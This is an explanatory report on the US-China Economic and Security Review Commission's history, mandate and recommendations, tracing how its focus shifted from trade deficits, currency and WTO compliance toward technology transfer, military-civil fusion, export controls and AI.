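# The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission's Shift from Trade toward Technology Competition

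## What the commission is and what Congress asked it to study

The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC) is a twelve-member advisory body in the US legislative branch. Congress created it in October 2000 to monitor, investigate and report on what trade and economic ties with China mean for US national security. The commission holds public hearings, pays for research and sends Congress an annual report with nonbinding recommendations.

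The commission published its first report in July 2002, seven months after China joined the World Trade Organization (WTO), whose members trade under common rules. The latest, the USCC's *2026 Annual Report to Congress* (2026), appeared on 18 November 2026. One part covers China's technology ambitions and includes a chapter on the "AI stack", the layers from chips and data centres to models and applications that an artificial intelligence (AI) system depends on. Between the two reports, the commission's attention moved from trade deficits, currency and WTO promises toward semiconductors, AI and export controls, while the law that directs its work changed less.

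### The trade vote of 2000

For twenty years, Chinese goods had entered the United States at ordinary tariff rates under a temporary arrangement that the president renewed each year and Congress could vote to end. Congress ended the yearly renewals by granting China permanent normal trade relations (PNTR) in a law of 10 October 2000, before China joined the WTO on terms negotiated with existing members.

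The U.S. Code's *United States-China Relations* (2011) reproduces the findings Congress attached to that law. Congress found that the US deficit in goods trade with China had grown from about $6 billion in 1989 to over $68 billion in 1999. A bilateral agreement of November 1999 would remove or greatly reduce the main barriers to American trade and investment if China complied. Congress judged China's record on earlier trade promises to be mixed.

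Twenty days later Congress created the commission, in section 1238 of the annual defence authorisation act rather than in a trade law. The USCC's *2002 Annual Report to Congress* (2002) said that PNTR had left a gap, because the executive branch was no longer required to send Congress periodic reviews of strategic relations with China. Senator Robert Byrd, one of the commission's founders, wanted to ensure that Congress would not "close our eyes to our national security concerns" as trade expanded. Mike Kuiken, a current commissioner, gave a similar account in ChinaTalk's *The China Commission's Report* and added that Congress meant the commission to monitor the executive branch as well as China.

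Congress was already concerned about technology. According to the Congressional Research Service's *China's Technology Acquisitions* (1999), a House select committee known as the Cox Committee released an 871-page report in May 1999 on China's acquisition of US nuclear weapon information, missile technology and high-performance computers. The committee's subject was technology transfer, the movement of know-how, equipment or research from one country to another by sale, investment, joint venture, study or theft. Much of the technology that worried Congress was dual-use, meaning that it has both civilian and military uses. For example, a fast computer can forecast the weather or help design a warhead.

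Export controls are the main legal tool against unwanted transfers. They ban the export of certain goods, software or know-how, or require a government licence first. A U.S. House of Representatives report of the period said that the Commerce Department controlled dual-use items under the Export Administration Act of 1979, while the State Department controlled munitions under the Arms Export Control Act. Congress repealed the national-security section of the 1979 act in August 2018, according to Counsel Stack's *50 U.S.C. § 4604*, but Commerce still controls dual-use items through its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS).

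Dual-use items are harder to set policy for than military goods. Larry Wortzel, a commissioner in 2002, wanted the United States to keep denying China all military goods. For dual-use items, he thought the existing licensing process was generally sound, and he favoured controls mainly where the United States had a unique capability with a clear military application.

### What it inherited

Section 1238 transferred to the new commission the staff, materials and leased offices of the U.S. Trade Deficit Review Commission, which Congress had set up in 1998 to study the causes and consequences of the US trade deficit with all countries. That earlier commission was temporary and was due to close ninety days after its final report. Its subjects included exchange rate manipulation and the effects of deficits on defence production and of technology transfer agreements on American manufacturing.

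Richard D'Amato, George Becker and Kenneth Lewis had sat on the trade-deficit body before they joined the new commission. Becker was a former president of the United Steelworkers, and Lewis was a retired shipping executive. D'Amato, who was chairman when the first report came out, had once been Byrd's foreign policy counsel.

Congress kept the appointment method it had used for the trade-deficit commission but added security requirements. Party leaders must still consult the senior members of the Senate Finance Committee and the House Ways and Means Committee, which handle trade, but they must also consult the armed services committees. Appointees need expertise in national security and US-China relations as well as the economic or business background that the older law called for.

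### Members, hearings and powers

Each of the four party leaders in Congress, two in the Senate and two in the House, chooses three of the twelve members. Terms last about two years, and members can serve again. Since 2003 the terms have ended in different years, so the members are not all replaced at once. Each member has one vote, and the members choose their own chair and vice chair. In 2025 Reva Price, a Democratic appointee, was chair and Randall Schriver, a Republican appointee, was vice chair. According to the USCC's *Commission Members* page, Schriver became chair for the 2026 cycle, with Kuiken, a Democratic appointee, as vice chair.

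By law, members cannot be federal officials and are paid by the day, so they often hold other positions. Kuiken, for instance, advises investors and sits on a national security advisory council at Anthropic, an AI developer with a commercial stake in some of the policies the commission now studies.

Kuiken told ChinaTalk that the commission usually holds six hearings a year, each co-chaired by a Republican and a Democrat. The public can attend or watch online without a reservation, according to the commission's notice for the first hearing of the 2026 cycle, on India. The commission may administer oaths and obtain information directly from the Defense Department, the Central Intelligence Agency and any other federal department. Members and the relevant staff hold security clearances for this purpose.

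The section of law that created the USCC does not include the power to subpoena witnesses, so a company can decline an invitation to discuss its business in China. Congress did provide for subpoenas that same month when it created the Congressional-Executive Commission on China, a separate body for human rights and the rule of law.

The commission submits its annual report to Congress in unclassified and classified forms. The deadline moved from March to June and then, in 2007, to December. Each report must contain recommendations for Congress, the president or both. The law specifically calls for advice on invoking Article XXI of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, which lets a country set aside trade rules to protect its security.

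The commission cannot write regulations, refuse export licences or impose tariffs, and Congress is free to ignore its recommendations. It has influence only when legislators turn a recommendation into a bill or officials take up an idea. Kuiken, who as a commissioner is not a neutral source, credits the commission with the idea for the BIOSECURE Act, which targets certain Chinese biotechnology companies.

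For the first report, the commission held nine hearings and heard 115 witnesses. Members also visited China, Japan, Taiwan and the WTO in Geneva. In *U.S.-China Security Review Commission Annual Report*, Byrd (2002) told the Senate that the report was "extensive, thorough, and disturbing in many respects". One commissioner, William Reinsch, dissented. He had run export controls at the Commerce Department.

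The commission has held fewer hearings and heard fewer witnesses in recent years. The USCC's *2025 Report to Congress* (2025) drew on six hearings and 50 witnesses, and all twelve members voted for it. It made 28 recommendations, and the members chose ten as the most important. The 2026 report has 30, again with ten priorities, according to Radio Free Asia's *美国会对华年度报告出炉* (2026). Commissioners visited Beijing, Shanghai and Hangzhou in July 2026. Li (2026) reported in *US congressional group plans annual visits to China after trade trip* that it was their first such trip since 2019.

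### The subjects Congress set

The commission's general duty has covered both trade and technology since 2000. Each report must analyse the national security implications of the trade and current balances with China "in goods and services, financial transactions, and technology transfers". Congress has also given the commission a more detailed list of subjects, and has written that list four times.

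The current code no longer contains the first list, but the commission printed it in an appendix to the 2002 report. It had ten subjects, and the first three all dealt with goods and technology reaching the Chinese military:

- the share of its trade with the United States that China devoted to military or dual-use systems;
- China's acquisition of advanced military or dual-use technology from the United States;
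- any other transfers by American companies to Chinese military systems.

Four more subjects dealt with trade and money: capital flows and currency manipulation, China's actions in the WTO, its trade with other major partners, and how much its trade surplus with the United States enlarged its military budget. The remaining three were Chinese official writings on military competition, China's military actions over the past year, and an overall assessment of the security challenge. The founding law listed technology first. The order is weak evidence of priority, but the law does show that technology was part of the commission's assignment from the start.

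Congress replaced these instructions on 20 February 2003 with a law that also added "Economic and" to the name of the US-China Security Review Commission. The law told the commission to focus on nine areas "in lieu of any other areas of work or study". China's compliance with the promises it made on joining the WTO became a separate area. Another area covered the shift of American production to China, including high-technology plants and research facilities, and its effects on jobs, living standards and the defence industry. It also covered the adequacy of US export control laws. The list included energy, Chinese fundraising in US capital markets and corporate reporting on investments in China, but not currency.

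A law of November 2005 cut the number of areas to eight and directed the commission to report "exclusively" on them, according to the text reproduced on the USCC's *Overview* page from that period. Corporate reporting was no longer a separate area, but WTO compliance, high-technology relocation and export controls remained.

The current list of eleven subjects dates from 19 December 2014 and appears in the U.S. Code's *United States-China Economic and Security Review Commission* section. Congress added China's cyber capabilities and operations, a long item on the Chinese military's planning, organisation and funding, and the safety of imported food, drugs and other products. It also restored currency practices to the list and moved WTO compliance into a broader item that covers other multilateral commitments, bilateral agreements, science and technology programmes, intellectual property and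 prison labour.

| Subject | 2000 (ten subjects) | 2003 (nine) | 2005 (eight) | 2014 (eleven) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WTO | Chinese actions there that affect US security | Compliance, as a separate item | Compliance, as a separate item | Compliance, in one item with other agreements |
| Currency | Manipulation, as a security matter | Absent | Absent | Currency management practices |
| Advanced technology | Acquisition from the United States | Relocation of high-technology and research facilities to China | Relocation of high-technology and research facilities to China | Relocation of advanced technology, intellectual property and research facilities to China |
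| Export controls | Only transfers that undermine non-proliferation law | Adequacy of US law | Adequacy of US law | Adequacy of US law |
| Cyber operations | Absent | Absent | Absent | A separate item |
| Semiconductors or AI by name | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |

The last row matters most for the commission's later work. Congress never instructed the commission to study semiconductors or AI, but the topics it did assign already cover them. A chip factory's move to China falls under the relocation of advanced technology, the sale of AI chips to Chinese companies under the adequacy of export control laws, and the Chinese military's use of AI under military modernisation. The 2003 wording would have covered the first two nearly as well as the 2014 wording.

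No later law has changed the list. The USCC's charter page shows every amendment to the founding section, and the only one after 2014 is a technical correction from December 2022 that updated a cross-reference to the law on federal advisory committees. In November 2025 the USCC cited the same amending laws and referred to the "11 directed research areas" of its mandate. The code still prints the nine areas from 2003 in a note beneath the section, which can mislead a reader who starts there.

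In 2003 and 2005 Congress tried to confine the commission to the areas on its list. The 2014 law instead lists eleven subjects under the original phrase "at a minimum", so the commission must cover them but may go further. Within those bounds, as commissioner Leland Miller told ChinaTalk, "the commissioners drive the agenda", and the staff test whether the evidence supports what the commissioners want to say.

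## Trade deficits, currency and WTO compliance as security questions

In its first report, the commission argued that trade with China could weaken American defence even if no weapon or secret changed hands. A country that buys far more than it sells may lose factories that its armed forces need for equipment in peacetime and for extra output in a war.

### From the trade deficit to the defence industry

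The argument began with the size of the US deficit in goods trade with China. The USCC put it at $11.5 billion in 1990, a peak of $87 billion in 2000 and $83 billion in 2001. China accounted for about 6.5% of American trade with the world but roughly a fifth of the total US trade deficit. In 2001 the United States bought $5.32 of goods from China for every dollar of goods it sold there. The equivalent figures were $2.20 for Japan and $1.38 for the European Union.

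The commission attributed part of this gap to production that had moved to China. Companies with foreign investors made 1% of China's exports in 1985 and 48% in 2000. About 18% of American imports from China in 2000 passed between related companies, such as a US firm and its Chinese affiliate. Motorola had invested $3.4 billion in eight Chinese joint ventures, which exported over $1 billion of goods a year. It cut jobs at its American plants as its Chinese production grew.

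The commission also looked at what kinds of goods China was selling, because a military can manage without domestic production of goods such as shoes. The Commerce Department keeps a list of advanced technology products, including computers and aircraft. Chinese sales of these goods to the United States rose from $0.16 billion in 1990 to $13.36 billion in 2001, while American sales to China rose from $1.24 billion to $7.24 billion. The United States ran a deficit with China in almost two-thirds of the 650 product lines on the list.

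The hardest claim to prove was that these imports weakened defence. The commission feared that military suppliers would come to depend on Chinese components and be unable to raise output in an emergency. It cited a 1992 exercise in which the Navy and the Commerce Department traced the supply chains of three major projects and found 115 items with a foreign dependency. That figure covered all foreign countries and predated most of the growth in Chinese technology exports. Nobody could produce a better figure for China, because customs codes did not match the government's list of militarily critical technologies. The commission asked Congress to have the codes and the list aligned, and to make companies report their investments, technology transfers and production shifts in China. It concluded only that reliance on Chinese imports "might in time" undermine the defence industrial base.

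Another argument was that China's trade surplus with the United States supplied hard currency that its military needed to buy advanced weapons abroad, so even US imports of toys could help pay for those weapons. China's foreign reserves reached $212.2 billion at the end of 2001, and the commission calculated that without the US surplus, China would have run a $60 billion deficit with everyone else. Chinese borrowers and companies had also raised about $20 billion in US capital markets in three years, and the commission wanted them to disclose more about their activities.

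Witnesses disagreed about the economic harm. William Overholt of Harvard University said that Americans had let shoe and shirt production go to China and concentrated on what they did better, which helped produce a long boom. Richard Trumka of the AFL-CIO, the main US union federation, pointed to 675,000 manufacturing jobs lost since July 2000. American interests could conflict even over a single loan. The Export-Import Bank, a US government lender, guaranteed $18 million so that Benxi Iron & Steel could buy American equipment. The sale supported 300 union jobs at a General Electric plant in Virginia, but the steelworkers' union objected that taxpayers were financing excess steel capacity.

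Some of the deficit had moved to China from other Asian countries as companies shifted assembly there. China's share of the US deficit with Asia rose from 20% in 1992 to 40% in 2001, while the total deficit with Asia grew from $91.7 billion to $212.5 billion. The deficit with the rest of Asia therefore also grew, from about $73 billion to about $128 billion, so relocation within Asia is unlikely to be the full explanation.

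### Reinsch's dissent

In his dissent from the 2002 report, William Reinsch accused the majority of "seeing the glass as half empty rather than half full". He accepted that China was far from being a democracy or a market economy, restricted market access and protected intellectual property poorly. But he thought the report ignored twenty years of progress, held China to a higher standard than other countries and fed a paranoia that could become self-fulfilling.

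Reinsch argued that American manufacturing had long been eroding, the trade deficit growing and the dollar too strong, for reasons that had little to do with China. Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and Malaysia had pursued policies similar to China's for years. China differed from them in the size of its economy, he said, and the United States had barely studied how to absorb so large a producer. He wanted a long-term programme to stay ahead in technology, which he called "running faster", instead of short-term protection.

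Reinsch also objected to particular remedies. He argued that new disclosure rules would politicise capital markets and encourage money to leave the country, and that reporting requirements and unilateral sanctions would burden American companies while European and Asian competitors took their business. He had a professional interest in the issue as president of the National Foreign Trade Council, which represented more than 500 companies.

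In the report's conclusion, the majority acknowledged that it had emphasised problems, and explained that Congress had told it to examine them. It agreed that many of the same issues had arisen with other countries, but argued that China was different because the deficit and foreign investment had grown so fast while political tensions and a military build-up continued. It said the same trends would have caused less concern in a country that the United States trusted. In a separate statement, commissioner Kenneth Lewis argued that trade in which the United States bought $103 billion of goods from China and sold it $16 billion, as in 2000, was neither reciprocal nor mutually advantageous.

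Reinsch and the majority therefore agreed on more of the economics than their tone suggests, and both considered China's scale unusual. The majority's strongest answer to him was the political argument that it matters which country has the factories if that country may become an adversary. But this does not address his point about causes, because restrictions on China would not restore American manufacturing if it was shrinking for domestic reasons.

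Larry Wortzel signed the report but shared some of Reinsch's doubts. He found several recommendations "protectionist for the wrong reasons" and thought displaced workers needed new skills. He would protect only industries that the country might depend on in a war.

### The currency complaint

China held its currency, the yuan, at about 8.28 to the dollar. At that rate, an American buyer pays $100 for a Chinese product priced at 828 yuan. At 6.62 yuan to the dollar, the same product would cost about $125, and a $100 American product would cost a Chinese buyer 662 yuan instead of 828. A cheap yuan thus helps Chinese companies both at home and abroad, much as an export subsidy combined with an import tariff would.

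Exchange controls required Chinese exporters to sell their dollar earnings to the central bank for yuan, and the bank kept large amounts of those dollars. If exporters had sold them on an open market, the extra demand for yuan would have raised its price. Ernest Preeg, a trade specialist at the Manufacturers Alliance, estimated that China had bought $150 billion in foreign currency since 1995. The USCC treated these purchases, together with China's trade surpluses and investment inflows, as evidence of currency manipulation.

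The simple example overstates how much prices would change, because many Chinese exports contained imported parts. If such parts account for $50 of the $100 price, a stronger yuan does not change their dollar cost. Only the Chinese half rises, to about $62.50, so the product sells for about $112.50. The commission's report cited an estimate that 80% of China's imports were capital goods and industrial inputs for its exporting zones.

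In 2002 the commission said that the United States should press China to change its exchange rate policy, but none of the six recommendations in its trade chapter mentioned the currency. By 2004 the subject had become a priority. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2004 Report to Congress* (2004) put the 2003 trade deficit with China at a record $124 billion, up more than 20% from 2002. Americans had bought $152 billion of Chinese goods and sold China $28 billion. The commission named the undervalued yuan as a key cause and reported that economists increasingly put the undervaluation at 15% to 40%. It also blamed China's state support for chosen industries and its limits on workers' rights, which kept wages low.

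The commission asked Congress to pass a law if the administration made no concrete progress. The law would direct the administration to act against China's exchange rate practices "through the WTO or otherwise". The commission wanted a substantially stronger yuan, tied to a basket of currencies instead of the dollar alone.

By 2004 the commission assumed the link between industry and security that it had earlier sought to establish. Its letter to Congress called the nation's economic health, including a strong manufacturing base, "a fundamental national security matter" and described this as a key assumption of its work. All eleven members then serving, including Reinsch, voted for the report.

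China ended the strict dollar peg in July 2005 and let the yuan rise by about 2%, far less than the commission wanted. In its report that November, the commission asked Congress to consider an across-the-board tariff on Chinese imports to force a significant revaluation. It invoked Article XXI, the security exception in world trade rules, to justify the tariff, arguing that the loss of manufacturing was a security concern.

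### WTO promises and the chip tax

China's promises to join the WTO included cutting average tariffs on goods of interest to the United States from 24% to 7%, lowering car tariffs from 80–100% to 25% by July 2006, and no longer requiring technology transfers as a condition of investment. President Bill Clinton had argued that membership would also encourage the rule of law and loosen the Communist Party's control. The USCC saw a risk that China would grow richer without becoming freer, and considered membership good for American security only if economic reform brought political freedom and widely shared prosperity.

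Even full compliance might not have reduced the deficit. In 1999 the US International Trade Commission estimated that China's entry into the WTO would raise American exports to China by about 10% and imports from China by about 7%. Applied to trade in 2000, those rates would lift exports from $16 billion to $17.6 billion and imports from $103 billion to about $110 billion, widening the deficit by more than $5 billion. William Lash, an assistant secretary of commerce, told the commission that the WTO was designed to open markets under common rules, not to address the trade deficit.

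The United States brought the first WTO complaint against China in March 2004, over semiconductors. China charged a 17% value-added tax on chips but refunded most of it to domestic producers, leaving them with an effective rate as low as 3%. China agreed in July 2004 to withdraw the refunds and did so by April 2005.

The commission published its 2004 report in June, while the dispute was still open. It listed "discriminatory tax treatment for domestic semiconductor production" among China's failures to comply with WTO rules, alongside subsidies, unjustified technical standards and weak protection of intellectual property. The commission had discussed the military uses of chips in the technology transfer chapter of its 2002 report. In the tax case, however, the United States complained that China's rules made it harder to sell chips there. Later export controls instead aimed to keep certain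 American chips out of China.

At this stage the commission mostly wanted the United States to use the WTO more forcefully. It called for more WTO cases, including ones on currency, piracy and export subsidies. It also wanted greater use of two safeguards in China's terms of entry, one of them for textiles, that allowed limits on import surges. The terms also included a special review of China's compliance, but the commission found that China had deliberately frustrated it. If that continued, the commission said, the United States should publish a separate review jointly with the European Union, Japan and other trading partners.

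The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission remained concerned about the money Chinese companies raised on stock markets. It expected that these companies, mostly state-owned, might raise as much as $23 billion in share offerings worldwide in 2004. Poor disclosure made it hard to tell which had links to the military or to weapons proliferation. The commission recommended banning American investment in companies that the U.S. government had sanctioned for proliferation, wherever their shares traded. The proposed ban was narrower than a general limit on Chinese listings and did not depend on the WTO.

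### Trade remedies outside the WTO

The commission's later proposals relied less on persuading China to keep its promises. In 2022 it asked Congress to order a review, within 90 days, of China's compliance with its WTO accession terms, and to consider suspending PNTR if China had failed to comply. It also proposed authority for retaliatory trade measures against China in support of allies under Chinese economic pressure. In 2024 it recommended that Congress repeal PNTR without first requiring a finding of noncompliance.

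Repeal would go further than a WTO complaint. A complaint concerns a particular practice, and the complaining country normally waits for a ruling before it retaliates. Repeal would remove the guarantee of ordinary tariff rates for all Chinese goods and could bring back the yearly reviews that Congress gave up in 2000. WTO members generally owe one another their best ordinary tariff rates, so charging higher rates to China alone would break WTO rules unless an exception, such as Article XXI, applied. In 2005 the commission had considered using Article XXI to change one policy, but by 2024 it wanted to withdraw China's trading status.

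The earlier reports help explain the change. In 2002 the commission noted that WTO rules did not cover most investment restrictions, price-fixing and cartels. By 2004 it had concluded that the promised political reform had not arrived and that China was obstructing the compliance review. Bringing more WTO disputes could address specific breaches, as the chip tax case did, but could do little about practices the rules did not cover.

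The executive branch has also acted under a domestic law, Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974, which lets the US Trade Representative (USTR) find a foreign practice unreasonable and propose a response. In November 2026 the USTR (2026) announced such findings on excess manufacturing capacity in 14 economies.

Tariffs have coincided with a smaller bilateral deficit. *US-China trade deficit falls to 20-year low* (IANS, 2026) reports that Trade Representative Jamieson Greer told senators the goods deficit with China fell to $200 billion in 2025, the lowest since 2005. China supplied about 9% of American imports, its smallest share since it joined the WTO. Greer credited the administration's tariffs. The deficit was still well above the $124 billion that alarmed the commission in 2004, though neither figure is adjusted for inflation.

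The commission's 2026 annual report still opens with trade. Its first chapter reviews the year in US-China economic and trade relations, according to the USCC contents page. Radio Free Asia reported that the commission expected China's worldwide goods surplus to exceed $1 trillion for a second consecutive year and described an economy with weak domestic demand, a depressed property market and too much manufacturing capacity. The surplus had passed $1 trillion by 10 November, eight days before the report came out, according to ABC News' *China's trade surplus surpasses $1 trillion for a 2nd straight year* (2026).

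One of the commission's original arguments was that American buyers financed China's reserves. This was plausible in 2001, when China's surplus with the United States was more than three times its overall surplus of $23 billion. The argument is weaker now, because the American deficit with China in 2025 equalled less than a fifth of China's worldwide surplus. Tariffs on trade with the United States now affect a much smaller part of what China earns abroad.

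The concern about dependence has lasted better, and the commission now applies it to specific supplies. Radio Free Asia reported that the 2026 recommendations include working with India to reduce American reliance on Chinese drug ingredients, through long-term purchase commitments and support for investment. The commission also wants closer monitoring of China's commodity exchanges. Its old interest in capital markets now focuses on Hong Kong, where mainland-controlled companies accounted for 96% of initial public offerings, by number, in the first half of 2026. The commission sees the city as an important source of international capital for Chinese technology companies.

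## Technology transfer, industrial policy and military-civil fusion

The commission's 2002 report dealt with technology in its last numbered chapter, after trade, capital markets and Taiwan. The commission found that China was acquiring dual-use technology legally through joint ventures, Western investment, Chinese-owned companies in the United States and approved exports. China was acquiring more sensitive technology through espionage. The commission expected China to have a modern industry able to build advanced weapons within ten years.

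Joint ventures were hard to police because both sides agreed to them. A foreign company wanted Chinese customers, and its local partner wanted designs, training or a research laboratory in return. *Technology Transfer to China*, a US government study, examined how far such bargains had "in effect" coerced American companies into giving up commercial technology. China promised as a WTO member not to require such transfers, but companies could still offer them to win business.

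Russia supplied nearly 90% of China's arms imports after 1990. Western companies sold China fewer weapons but helped build up its arms industry. China's newest guided-missile frigate, for example, had a German diesel engine. The commission complained that Western governments had no common policy on dual-use sales to China, so a buyer that Washington turned down could try Europe, Israel or Japan.

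The chapter also described a reform of Chinese industry that became central to the commission's later work. In 1997 the Communist Party called for close coordination between the military and civilian sectors, with the civilian sector serving the military. The commission said China was building "an integrated production system viable for both military and civilian purposes". It called chips a foundation of all modern weapons and listed AI among the technologies behind a new style of warfare in which China planned to invest heavily.

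### The first export-control proposals

The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission held a hearing on military and dual-use exports in January 2002. It heard from specialists in Chinese weapons programmes and from businesses that export controls would affect, represented by Intel, the Semiconductor Industry Association and a machine-tool maker.

US officials approved 893 licences for exports to China in 2001, most of them for telecommunications equipment, powerful computers and chips. The Commerce Department approved 23 licences for powerful computers, worth $10.9 million, in 2000 but only two, worth $3.9 million, in 2001. The USCC inferred that most sales of such computers no longer needed a licence. American companies could not sell them directly to the Chinese military but could sell them to government agencies. The commission warned that a machine that went to a university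 or a state-owned toy factory could easily end up in weapons research. It reported that the Chinese Academy of Engineering Physics had illegally used American computers to simulate warhead detonations.

The chapter ended with three recommendations, which the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2002 Annual Report Recommendations* (2002) also lists. Congress should require:

- a yearly classified assessment by the Defense Department and the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) of Chinese attempts to obtain weapons-related technology;
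- checks on buyers of sensitive exports, both before officials grant a licence and after delivery;
- regular reports on scientific cooperation between the two governments, with a coordinating group in the executive branch to set standards for transfers.

These proposals would have given the government more information about what China was acquiring, but none would have banned a new class of exports. Elsewhere in the report, the commission asked for a review of whether to control technology that helped Beijing watch or censor its own people.

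### What military-civil fusion means

Military-civil fusion is China's policy of joining civilian and military research and industry so that each can use the other's advances. *Opening Statement of Vice Chairman Robin Cleveland* (2019) called it "a whole-of-nation effort" to link commercial production, institutional research and military programmes.

Military-civil fusion requires an arrangement that passes dual-use technology, or what engineers learn from it, to the military. A sale of such technology is not enough by itself, because a Chinese airline that buys navigation equipment may use it only to fly passengers.

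Military-civil fusion is meant to give the Chinese military better technology, so a defence company that makes civilian goods is not an example of it. The many ordinary businesses that the military ran in the 1990s gave it money instead. The 2002 report found that their assets had helped to pay for ports, bases and warehouses.

Espionage is a way of obtaining technology without the owner's consent. Fusion governs how civilian and military organisations share technology once it is in China, whether they bought it, stole it or invented it. The two can work together, but a perfectly legal purchase can also feed a weapons programme. A hypothetical example shows how:

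1. A Chinese university orders a powerful computer from an American company to study airflow around high-speed trains. The company compares the machine's performance with the limits on the US control list.
2. If the machine exceeds the limits, the company applies for a licence. Officials ask who the buyer is and what the computer is for, and the university answers truthfully.
3. The computer arrives, and the university's engineers use it to design trains.
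4. A year later, a missile institute signs a research agreement with the university and gains access to the computer over a network.
5. The institute's engineers use it to model airflow around a missile, and pass the results to a weapons factory.

The control could fail at the first step, because a computer below the limits needs no licence and no official reviews the sale. At the second step, officials can investigate the buyer's current activities and military ties, but not an agreement it has not yet signed. A later inspection might also miss the problem, since the computer is still at the university and running the train software. A licence could forbid military use, but inspectors would need the computer's usage records to enforce this.

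The checks the commission proposed in 2002 would work best against false buyers and relocated computers. They would be less effective against shared access, which becomes more likely as civilian and military researchers work together.

### From espionage to industrial plans

The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2007 Report to Congress* (2007) called Chinese espionage "the single greatest risk to the security of American technologies". In one case, two engineers tried to carry an American firm's microprocessor designs to China, where they had a company waiting in Hangzhou, funded by local and provincial governments and a national technology programme. In another, a software engineer tried to sell military training software to a Chinese naval research centre. The commission reported that the number of cases was overwhelming American investigators.

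These cases show that espionage was happening and that parts of the Chinese state paid for some of it. The commission did not measure espionage and legal transfers on the same scale, so the cases do not establish that espionage mattered more. The report found that China's defence industries modernised fastest where they were most integrated into global production and research, which suggests that ordinary business contributed a great deal.

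The recommendations mostly concerned protection at home. The New York Sun's *China Spying No. 1 Threat to U.S. Technology* reported that the commission wanted stronger counterintelligence to stop the theft of manufacturing expertise. According to InternetNews' *U.S. Panel Urges Vigilance on China Spying, Cyber War*, the commission also asked Congress to examine the programmes that protect critical computer networks. AFP's *China pursuing aggressive spying program* (2007) reported that it called for immediate steps to identify the country of origin of every component in American weapons. The commission had worried about foreign parts since 2002, but now it also feared that a supplier might tamper with them.

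The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission also examined China's plans for directing its industries. Industrial policy means state support for chosen industries through measures such as subsidies, directed credit and procurement rules. In December 2006 Beijing named seven strategic industries that it would keep under "absolute control", including armaments, telecommunications and civil aviation. It planned to stay heavily involved in five more, including information technology and cars.

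Under a separate fifteen-year science plan, China aimed to surpass Western technology rather than catch up with it, and to rely less on imports and more on Chinese invention. The plan's large engineering projects included high-end chips, chip manufacturing, mobile broadband and large aircraft. The commission saw a weakness in the plan's assumption that officials could order innovation from above, and noted that politicians kept control of research decisions that some Chinese scientists wanted to make themselves.

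James Mulvenon, a specialist on the Chinese military, explained to the commission how these civilian plans could strengthen the armed forces. He described a "digital triangle" of the military, commercial information technology companies and state-backed research institutes. Companies developed equipment for civilian customers, partly with state research money, and the military then bought or adapted it. The share of Chinese research funding that came from business rose from 30% in 1994 to 64% in 2004, so the military had more reason to look to companies for new technology. The commission called this arrangement civil-military integration, a term that preceded military-civil fusion.

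Computer espionage remained a concern in the commission's next annual report, which warned that attacks on civilian, government and military networks were increasing, according to Dark Reading's *China Targets U.S. Computers For Espionage, Report Warns* (2008). But the commission still treated Chinese industrial policy largely as a threat to American business. In March 2009 it held a hearing on the policy's effects on "U.S. Companies, Workers and the American Economy" and published a study of subsidies to the industries that Beijing had named. Ten years later, it asked what similar policies did for the Chinese military.

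### Made in China 2025 and its military uses

China's government issued Made in China 2025 in May 2015. The plan listed ten sectors for state support, including information technology, robotics, aerospace, electric vehicles, new materials and advanced medicine. Its target was for Chinese suppliers to provide 70% of core components and basic materials by 2025. Several of its priorities had already appeared in the fifteen-year plan, but Made in China 2025 showed foreign companies more clearly how much of the market Beijing wanted for Chinese companies.

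The commission's 2017 annual report examined the policy in a section on computing, robotics and biotechnology. It found that Beijing was combining state finance, barriers to foreign companies, overseas acquisitions and recruitment, and sometimes espionage, to build firms that could dominate those industries. It also warned that technology American companies shared with commercial partners in China could reach the Chinese military. The commission recommended that the US government identify where it was falling behind and write a plan to strengthen American science and technology. The proposal resembled the "running faster" that William Reinsch had urged in his 2002 dissent.

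In 2018 the commission turned to 5G, the fifth generation of mobile networks, and to the everyday devices that connect to them. It found that state support had helped Chinese companies gain a strong position in network equipment and in setting technical standards. Importing this equipment carries a different risk from exporting technology to China, because a supplier that builds and updates an American network might be able to spy on it or disrupt it. The commission asked Congress to have the telecommunications agencies identify steps toward a fast and secure 5G network and say whether they needed new legal powers. It also asked for a yearly report on the risks that Chinese suppliers posed to the federal government.

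Military-civil fusion had meanwhile become a national strategy. The Strategy Bridge's *In Military-Civil Fusion, China is Learning Lessons from the United States* dates its formal launch to 2015. China set up a central commission to direct it in January 2017, and an August 2017 plan prioritized biology, AI and quantum technology.

The USCC held a hearing on China's military-civil fusion strategy on 7 June 2019. The hearing record, *Technology, Trade, and Military-Civil Fusion* (U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, 2019), covers AI, new materials and new energy. Lee (2019) said in *Opening Statement of Commissioner Thea Lee* that the hearing would assess China's ambitions and progress toward global leadership in those sectors. Batteries and new materials have large civilian markets but can also improve submarines and aircraft.

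The 2019 annual report devoted a section to the same subjects. It found that military-civil fusion was meant to promote economic growth as well as military strength, and that the policy's breadth and secrecy raised the risk that American universities and companies would unknowingly help the Chinese military. Its recommendations included studies of China's influence on technical standards and of its efforts to obtain sensitive technology through researchers and students at American universities. In 2021 the commission extended its work on Chinese technology policy to synthetic biology, cloud computing, new forms of transport and digital currency.

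The titles of the 2019 hearings give a rough idea of the commission's priorities. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission (2019) listed eight hearings, on subjects including space, biotechnology, the Chinese military and American companies in China. No title mentioned the trade deficit, currency or the WTO.

### Why the emphasis changed

The commission itself attributed the shift to changes in China. In 2007 it pointed to Beijing's new aim of surpassing the West and to military advances, such as a new submarine, that had surprised American intelligence. In 2019 Cleveland acknowledged that China had long encouraged civilian industry to work with the military, but she argued that these efforts had "evolved and deepened" under President Xi Jinping and now posed "a new strategic threat".

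Congress had not changed the commission's mandate since 2014, but in August 2018 it passed two important laws as part of the annual defence authorisation act. The first, the Foreign Investment Risk Review Modernization Act, strengthened the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, a group of federal agencies that reviews foreign purchases for security risks. The committee had mainly reviewed deals that gave a foreign buyer control of an American business. It could now also review some non-controlling stakes in companies with critical technology, important infrastructure or sensitive personal data.

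The Export Control Reform Act gave the Commerce Department a permanent legal basis for dual-use controls and required the government to identify "emerging and foundational technologies" essential to national security. The two laws covered different routes for technology transfer. For example, the investment committee could examine a Chinese fund's purchase of part of an American chip designer, while export controls would apply if the designer sent its plans to a partner in China. An early version of the investment bill would have covered some joint ventures abroad, but Congress left those to export controls.

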